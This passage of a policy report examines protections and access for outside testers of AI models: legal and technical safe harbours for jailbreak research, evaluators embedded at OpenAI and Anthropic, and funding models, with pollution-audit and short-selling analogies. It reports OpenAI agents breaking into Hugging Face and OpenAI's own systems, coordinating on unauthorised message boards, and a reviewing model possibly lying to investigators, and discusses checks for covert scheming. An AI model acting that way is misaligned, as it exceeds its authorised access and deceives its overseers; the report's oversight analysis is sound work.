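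Longpre and colleagues used conversations with other researchers to describe how the uncertainty changes those researchers' work. Some choose harmless prompts over dangerous ones, or tell only close contacts what they have found. Much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. The conversations are good evidence that researchers are afraid, but only weak evidence of how much testing this prevents.

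### Two kinds of safe harbour

The same paper first proposed an AI safe harbour. It examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several already had safe harbours for people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but these did not cover jailbreaks or harmful answers. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for suspended accounts, and that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their policies.

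Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two separate commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. Under their model wording, the developer also treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any term of service that would forbid the work. In a technical safe harbour, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to restore wrongly suspended accounts. It also promises not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

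In the condition for taking part, the legal promise reduces L (legal trouble) and the technical promise reduces A (lost access). For the hypothetical team in the earlier example, a promise not to sue would have removed only a quarter of L and A combined. The real proportions are unknown, but suspensions have been recorded and no lawsuits are known, which suggests that many testers would gain more from the technical promise.

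In their open letter of March 2024, the researchers asked for both. They mainly complained that people who test AI for safety lacked the protection that people who look for security holes already had. After reading a draft of the paper, and before it came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

A company cannot exempt testers from criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even to show that a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidance or, where appropriate, legal protection to testers who handle illegal content.

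### What developers promised in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the 2024 review of seven companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) collected new evidence on 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among those 48 policies, 67% contained a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the 120 policies that did not mention AI flaws. These figures imply that about one in five of the 264 companies offered any safe harbour.

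Even that figure overstates the protection for someone who tests a model's safeguards, because a policy can contain a safe harbour but exclude jailbreaks from its scope. Piao and colleagues found that eight of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks ruled them out as reportable flaws. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. Neither is a reason to sue or ban the person who found a jailbreak, though both are reasons not to pay for every one.

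Anthropic's written protection is narrow. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address but promises nothing about the testing that produced them, and the policy includes no commitment to keep accounts open. The company's bug bounty terms of May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks and let Anthropic decide what counts as good faith.

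People who want permission to attack Anthropic's safeguards can apply to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to a version of the latest model and a set of harmful biological questions to try on it. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from publishing any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has already fixed, so the public may never learn what they found.

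OpenAI's promise is broader. In November 2025, OpenAI said on its bug bounty page that it would not reward jailbreaks but would provide safe harbour for "model issues research" under its rules. It also authorised researchers to test within the policy, which overrides any conflicting agreement. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which followed in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as those that make a model use rude language.

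How readily a company welcomes reports of AI flaws is a poor guide to the legal protection it offers researchers. Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta in their most supportive group because these companies explain clearly which AI flaws they want to hear about. They placed OpenAI in a less supportive group that sends such reports through a separate channel. Yet OpenAI's safe harbour covers model research, while Anthropic's disclosure policy does not.

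Developers who want to go further can adopt a standard text. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research in January, and its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* comes close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. It also agrees to confirm their good faith if someone else sues them. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions. In May 2026, the field for this safe harbour was blank in Anthropic's HackerOne listing.

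### Choices in drafting a promise

The definition of good faith determines who can rely on the promise. Anthropic requires researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding a flaw and reporting it to the company. Under a strict reading, a journalist who also wants a story or an academic who also wants a paper could lose protection. IBM (2025) protects only people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing. HackerOne drops "solely" from its AI wording and asks testers to avoid harm and use their findings primarily to promote safety.

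HackerOne's version is better for challenges, because few people spend weeks attacking a model without hoping for money, reputation or a publication. Motives are also hard to prove, but a drafter can avoid most arguments about them by listing forbidden conduct, such as entering other people's accounts, keeping private data or demanding payment for silence. Most of HackerOne's examples of bad faith are conduct of this kind. One is copying a system to build a competing product, but a rival that only tests a safety claim could still qualify for protection.

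Registration would help a developer tell researchers from attackers. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty requires participants to use a HackerOne email address and label their traffic. But a developer who knows which traffic comes from testers could treat it differently, and then the results would not show what an ordinary user can do. Registration also tends to favour people with connections. Longpre and colleagues describe applicants to companies' research programmes who never heard back, and a strong impression that knowing OpenAI staff improved one's chances.

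One compromise is for testers to register their research plans without telling the developer. Before starting, a tester would file a short description of the work with a university, which would open it only if the developer suspended the tester's account or threatened to sue. The developer could then check that the plan existed before the dispute. Longpre and colleagues sketch a similar combination of advance registration and appeals.

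The most important condition of a legal safe harbour, in their view, is that the company does not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith. If the company can withdraw its promise by declaring the tester dishonest, the promise removes little of L. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its older text for security research, refers both sides to "common security research best practices" when they disagree. It doesn't name anyone to apply that standard, and AI testers have fewer settled practices to refer to. The panel that rules on disputed challenges could also decide these cases, with a court as the last resort.

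Quick decisions matter more in disputes over account access than in lawsuits. A 30-day appeal would have used up over two-fifths of the time outsiders had to test Claude Fable 5.1 before its successor came out. A rule could require a developer to restore access within a few days unless it gives the panel specific evidence of harm.

The promise to protect testers also needs to state clearly when protection begins. Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and guarantees the old terms only for flaws reported before the change. HackerOne's text covers research reported while the programme is active. Under either wording, someone who spends two months on a test could lose protection the day before filing the report. It would be safer to apply the rules in force when the testing began.

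A safe harbour that covers testing but not publication gives testers only partial protection. Anthropic says that it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, yet it tells them to wait for written notice and sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days but does not guarantee it. If permission never comes, the tester must either stay silent or publish and lose the safe harbour. The 2024 model rules avoid this by requiring secrecy only for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, or where publication would be illegal. Protection should continue after that period ends, whatever its length.

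Finally, each company can make promises only on its own behalf. HackerOne's text includes a warning that the company cannot authorise research on third parties' systems. If a tester attacks a chatbot that one company built on another's model, a promise from the first company may not stop the second from banning or suing the tester.

### Attackers who pose as researchers

Developers worry that a safe harbour would give criminals an excuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards.

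This is a weak objection to the legal safe harbour. As Longpre and colleagues point out, the protection depends on what a person did, and anyone who claims it must be able to justify their conduct afterwards. An attacker who used the instructions, sold the jailbreak or never reported it would not qualify, and the developer could still sue. The threat of a civil suit mainly deters people with a reputation or a job to lose, and is unlikely to stop many who are already prepared to commit a serious crime.

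The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because suspensions are often part of the safeguard. The hypothetical claim about Model M, for example, relied on them. If people could avoid suspension by calling themselves researchers, attackers would do the same. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers without placing a notable burden on developers.

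One of two proposed protections is for universities, government bodies or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance, with each organisation answerable for any misuse of the access it grants. The University of Michigan played a similar role when outside academics studied Meta's social media data. The proposal's proponents concede that developers could undermine this system by choosing only a few partners or leaving out their critics.

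The other option is to let the developer suspend accounts as usual and restore those of genuine researchers on appeal. This keeps the safeguard working during the test and makes the result more realistic. If a safety claim relies on suspensions, testers should record how many attempts they made before the account was suspended, which they couldn't measure with an exempt account.

Appeals could restore many accounts by mistake, because genuine testers are probably a small minority of the people a developer suspends. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts, 100 of them belong to honest testers, and everyone appeals. A reviewer who recognises every honest tester but wrongly believes 1% of the others would restore 100 honest accounts and 99 by mistake. If only people who had filed a plan beforehand could appeal, and one in twenty of those who weren't honest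 testers had filed one, the mistakes would fall to about five. The real number would be higher, since people who prepare a false plan are likely to be better liars.

Whether those mistakes are acceptable depends on the harm. Wrongly restoring a few accounts does little harm when the jailbreaks produce insults or simple malware, because an attacker can usually open another account. With biological weapons, one mistake could be catastrophic, and no later lawsuit would repair the damage. Developers therefore have a good case for approving testers in that area in advance and keeping the most dangerous answers secret. They could still let those testers publish that a safeguard failed, on which version, and after how much effort. Anthropic's current agreement does not allow this without Anthropic's consent.

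## Setting the terms of access for evaluators inside a company

A safe harbour protects people who test what they can already reach. It doesn't give them access to a company's training records or oblige its staff to answer questions, and many safety claims rest on that kind of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and watches what models do in everyday use. Outsiders can check the results only if OpenAI gives them access. Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer do get access, but the developer largely sets the terms, and so largely determines which claims they can check.

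### What each depth of access makes testable

The most limited form of access is the public interface, which is the chat service or programming interface that customers use. But it is the only way to check a claim about the product customers get. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new filter applies to the public service, so an evaluator given a special internal version would be testing a different system.

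Testing a claim that a model can't do something requires a version without safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace rare weapons experts. If Fable 5.1, the version with stricter safeguards, refuses to discuss a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing such a version is risky for the developer. After incidents in outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for lowered safeguards and internet access.

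Some safety claims are about what an attacker could do by retraining a model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see whether an attacker could push it past the danger thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) reviewed these experiments and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines kept the review narrow. To check the claim directly, an evaluator would have needed the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) before release, and the computing power to retrain the model.

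Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw reasoning can show that a model passed a test because it recognised the test, so evaluators need access to it to check a claim that this didn't happen. OpenAI, for example, gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. Raw reasoning is more useful for finding a bad motive than for ruling one out, because it may omit something that affected the model's answer.

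Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's newest agreements, quotes four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, will assess. One is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developer's intentions. Tests of the finished model can't settle this, because the model may have learned to hide such behaviour. Evaluators need the training code and data, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

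Another of the four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To check it, evaluators need logs of what the models did and what the monitors flagged, because new experiments would show only what the models do now.

Interviews with staff are the best way to check whether a company follows its own rules. The records of OpenAI's alignment evaluations might show a pass for every model even if someone had lowered the pass mark the night before, and only the people involved would know. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees that "they help you find your blind spots."

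An evaluator often needs several kinds of access at once. It is hard to interpret logs without interviewing employees, or to verify what employees say without logs. A developer could therefore list, beside each published claim, the records and people an evaluator would need to check it. Readers could then see when a developer has made a claim about its training but offered evaluators only the finished model.

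### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in detail.

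OpenAI first planned to host the investigators for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. After the investigators noted this gap in their second draft report, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. METR estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had just over a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

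They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read in six days. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. After cyber filters obstructed their analysis, OpenAI also gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

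About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using one of the models under investigation to read the evidence. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post that Mother Jones quoted, that its outputs were often wrong or overconfident. The investigators could have checked its analysis with another company's model, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems or run a rival's model inside them.

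The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could help explain why so many joined in. The investigators could not follow up this lead because it was outside their scope.

OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7–13 July, which covers nearly all of the transcripts but is shorter than the formal scope. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the attack on Hugging Face, but provides almost none about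 whether OpenAI responded well. On the same day, OpenAI published its own report, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and did not verify.

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and context about how it had trained and used an internal model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

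That statement does not cover changes the investigators made themselves. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and in response the investigators corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to a footnote, METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators said they still stood by their substantive claims.

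The footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't tell whether the published version understates anything. But it shows that a developer can influence a report without making a threat. The investigators worried partly that companies might not admit any outsiders in future, so even evaluators who did not care about their own next contract would have felt the pressure.

### What evaluators asked for and what they were offered

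In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. Besides rules on ownership and payment, its signatories asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' data. This would include the systems, tools and rooms that senior staff use for similar assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

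The signatories also wanted several evaluators at each company and direct communication between evaluators and the board. They asked for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only temporary redactions on narrow grounds. The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as one way to formalise such conditions, and links to work by early adopters including METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

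OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the terms of these agreements, and of Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, with the Forum's minimum. It also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and reporting by Mother Jones, Mowshowitz and Reuters.

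| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's minimum | Models, incidents and company practices | Equal to highly privileged employees, with private staff conversations | Exceptions for data about customers and other third parties |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Narrower than METR proposed |
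| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI approves the staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |
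| Faculty at Anthropic | Not settled in October 2026 | Not settled in October 2026 | Not settled in October 2026 |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, which gives it more freedom than the seven fixed questions of the Hugging Face investigation did. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal. Mother Jones also criticizes OpenAI's power, in many cases, to approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote is OpenAI's own statement.

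Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms nearly meet the Forum's demand for transparency. OpenAI also meets part of the demand for more than one evaluator, since it has four, although Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's work as resembling a contract job for the company.

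Evaluators get less access than employees in all of the published descriptions. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, those most important for assessing key safety claims. ITPro quoted OpenAI's list of shared resources, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, though each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs.

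Some restrictions on evaluators' access are reasonable. An evaluator who studies training data doesn't need every employee's messages, and each additional person with access to a model's weights makes theft somewhat easier. But OpenAI decides what an assessment needs, and evaluators can rarely predict which records will matter. The Hugging Face investigators discovered only after they had begun that their first sample was weak.

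A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements also cover training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomed this and wrote on 28 November that the programme plausibly satisfied OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI executives signed in September. He also concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements can be right because the accord did not say how independent reviews should work.

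Anthropic's arrangement is harder to assess. In September the company named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters reported in October that the two had yet to settle what evaluators could see and how they would report. Without those terms, customers can learn very little from knowing who the evaluator is.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

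Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the first agreements, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) published. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said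 OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it when she no longer did.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described. It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on working with outsiders and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

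The public evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, and METR declined to comment. The researchers and OpenAI each have an interest in defending their own conduct. The researchers may also have broken a rule that the company enforces more strictly against people who talk to outsiders.

The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Nobody independent has confirmed this, but employees do have an incentive to say little. They gain little by answering an evaluator's awkward questions and may lose their careers if they disclose too much. If they don't know what the company allows them to disclose, the safest answer is a vague one. Interviews would then be much less useful to evaluators, even if their contract promised as many as they wanted.

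OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research could make this better or worse. Employees on the list of approved staff at least know they have permission to talk. But if someone not on the list contacts Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would be identifying themselves to their employer. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

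Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. But the rule makes it hard to report facts that only employees know, such as pressure to approve a model before a deadline. If OpenAI didn't confirm such a fact, Apollo could report only that it had asked for confirmation and not received it, and readers would have to guess why.

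A better agreement would authorise every employee to answer questions within the evaluator's scope without a manager in the room. It would list the few subjects that staff must not discuss, such as customers' data. If the company accused someone of breaking the rules, it would have to state the alleged breach in writing, and a person outside the management chain would review any dismissal. OpenAI could still dismiss an employee who leaked secrets, but it would have to show the independent reviewer what the employee had leaked.

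### Access as a reward, and how to weaken its influence

Access is worth money and reputation to an evaluator, even one that takes no fee. It also allows research that no outsider could otherwise do. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Only three had no company involvement, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. Every listed evaluation of a GPT or Claude model was a partnership. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

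In this hypothetical example, an evaluator values another year of access at $1 million. It expects a 90% chance of renewal after a mild report and a 70% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report therefore costs it $200,000 in expectation, even if nobody at the company mentions renewal. This cost is A in the condition for taking part, but here it affects the evaluator after the test as well as before, and can discourage it from publishing a result it already has.

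Under current arrangements, evaluators have reason to consider whether a company will work with them again. OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to METR's second assessment, of the company's monitoring, when it announced the first. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. A new evaluator therefore has to earn Anthropic's trust before publishing without approval. This gives the newcomer a motive to avoid displeasing the company in the meantime, though Anthropic may only want to learn whether the newcomer can keep secrets.

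An evaluator with a fixed term can publish an early finding without losing access the next day, provided that the developer can end the agreement only for a serious breach. But the term has to be long. A company that repeatedly renewed a six-week pilot would decide whether to continue access eight or nine times a year. With a two-year term, it would decide only once every two years, although evaluators would still have that decision in mind as it approached. Banning renewal would remove the reward entirely, but evaluators would be replaced just as they had learned how the company's systems worked. A two-year term that can be ended early only if an outside panel agrees seems a reasonable compromise.

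**Access required by law.** The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, supported draft rules that would spell out this power. The act mentions programming interfaces and other technical means, "including source code". The draft adds model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its employees. That would come much closer to the Forum's minimum than OpenAI's agreements do.

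A developer could not punish a harsh report by withdrawing access that the law required. In the example, the chance of renewal would no longer depend on the developer, so most of the $200,000 cost would disappear. However, the right of access would belong to the Commission and the experts it appointed, not to METR or a university, and those experts would have a reason to please the Commission. This is still an improvement because the Commission isn't selling the model. But a government with a political interest in a company could misuse the same power. A legal right to enter also can't make employees speak freely unless it comes with protection for them.

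A company can give several evaluators access at once, so that if one plays down a flaw, another may report it. Suppose three evaluators find the same flaw and each has a 30% chance of playing it down. If they decided independently, the chance that all three would play it down would be 2.7% (0.3³). The true figure would be higher because all three depend on the same company.

The remedy also works only when the evaluators' tasks overlap. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly examine different things. METR and Apollo both look for misbehaviour in training and might contradict each other, but no other evaluator is assigned to check Transluce's view of OpenAI's alignment tests. A larger pool can even strengthen the developer's position by making a critical evaluator easier to replace. A scheme could counter this by requiring at least two evaluators for each important claim and having someone other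 than the developer choose the second.

Developers' fear of leaks may work against this remedy. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and whether to have lab employees observe them. A bar on simultaneous work would protect trade secrets but make an evaluator more dependent on the one developer it works for. Applying the bar to individual staff instead of the whole organisation would give much of the same protection. OpenAI's protocols already include cool-off periods, another way to deal with people who move between companies.

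An evaluator can also publish what it asked for and did not get. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied fuller transcripts after the investigators had written down what was missing, and the prospect of a public report showing the gap may have encouraged it to do so. OpenAI's footnote about METR's narrower scope also gave critics something specific to question.

Publishing refusals can't force a developer to open its records, and a company that attracts little attention may not mind the embarrassment. Evaluators may also hesitate to list refusals for the same reason they hesitate to publish a harsh finding. A standard form would reduce that problem. Every evaluator would have to record each request, its date, what the developer supplied and when, and the developer's reason for withholding the rest, so completing the form would not be an accusation. The form should count refused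 interviews without naming the employees, who have more to lose than the evaluator does.

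## Choosing who pays the evaluators

Whoever pays evaluators usually decides which claims they test and whether to hire them again. The source of the money can therefore influence a report even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

### What each payer rewards

A developer that wants to find flaws before attackers do has good reason to hire a tough evaluator, as long as the report stays private. If it needs a report to show customers or a court, it does better with an evaluator who finds little. The same developer may want both kinds of report, so an evaluator's tough private reports are weak evidence that its published ones are equally tough.

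Governments can pay evaluators who would otherwise depend on developers, but officials have their own interests. An agency that approved a model may not welcome evidence that the approval was a mistake. In the Fable 5 dispute, a senator asked whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the government. Fixing an evaluator's budget for several years would make it harder for officials to punish the evaluator for one report.

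Donors will pay for a careful test even if it finds no problem, and few other payers will. However, donors also choose what gets tested. A donor who worries that people will lose control of AI will probably fund tests for scheming before tests for bad medical advice, which may never be funded.

A levy would make every developer pay into a common fund, for example in proportion to revenue, and the fund would hire the evaluators. A developer couldn't lower its bill by finding a more lenient evaluator. The levy would have to be compulsory, because the companies with the most to hide would be the first to leave a voluntary one. But if developers appointed the fund's managers, they could still get lenient evaluators for the whole industry. The fund should also buy computing at normal prices, so that evaluators would not need gifts like the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face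 investigators.

A rival developer that pays evaluators rewards them for damaging results, but it has no reason to have them look for flaws that its own model shares. Jailbreaks often work on several models, so the rival would leave some of the most important ones untested.

### Betting on a fall in the share price

An investor can also pay for a challenge by selling the developer's shares short. The investor borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back more cheaply after bad news comes out. This gives a tester a source of income that the developer does not control.

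The best-known example comes from medical devices. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers, defibrillators and home monitors made by St. Jude Medical. Instead of reporting them to the manufacturer, it took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, and agreed to share the profits from betting against St. Jude's shares. Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August, and the shares fell by about 5% that day. A fall of that size would earn $1 million before costs on a hypothetical short position of $20 million.

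St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan objected that one apparent device crash could have an innocent explanation. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that an attacker could use flaws in the home transmitter to reach a patient's implant, and St. Jude released a fix. In August the agency approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

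The challenge was therefore at least partly right, and it led to repairs. But patients and anyone who might have wanted to exploit the flaw learned of it more than four months before the first repair. Muddy Waters withheld some technical details, which reduced the risk of an attack but did not remove it. A short seller also earns money when other investors believe a claim, whether or not a judge later upholds it. It can close its position within days, long before a panel has reproduced anything, so it has a strong motive to exaggerate.

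Short selling would work less well for AI than for medical devices. It requires shares that investors can borrow, and a flaw in one model may hardly affect the share price of a company as large as Google. Evidence that a model is more dangerous than its developer admitted may also suggest that it is more capable, so some investors might buy shares. A scheme that allowed short sellers to challenge claims would at least have to require them to disclose their positions and report urgent dangers to the developer first.

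### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing who pays evaluators can change what they report comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment conducted with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system the researchers studied, each plant chose and paid a private firm to visit three times a year, measure its emissions and report to the regulator.

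Under this system, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) at a textile plant, the most common type, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a median of ten days after the audit.

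In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

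Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, since plants just above the limit were unlikely to be punished severely even if auditors reported them honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than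 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The result for false reports is stronger than that for emissions, because a few plants with extremely high readings account for part of the fall in average pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall by about half, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

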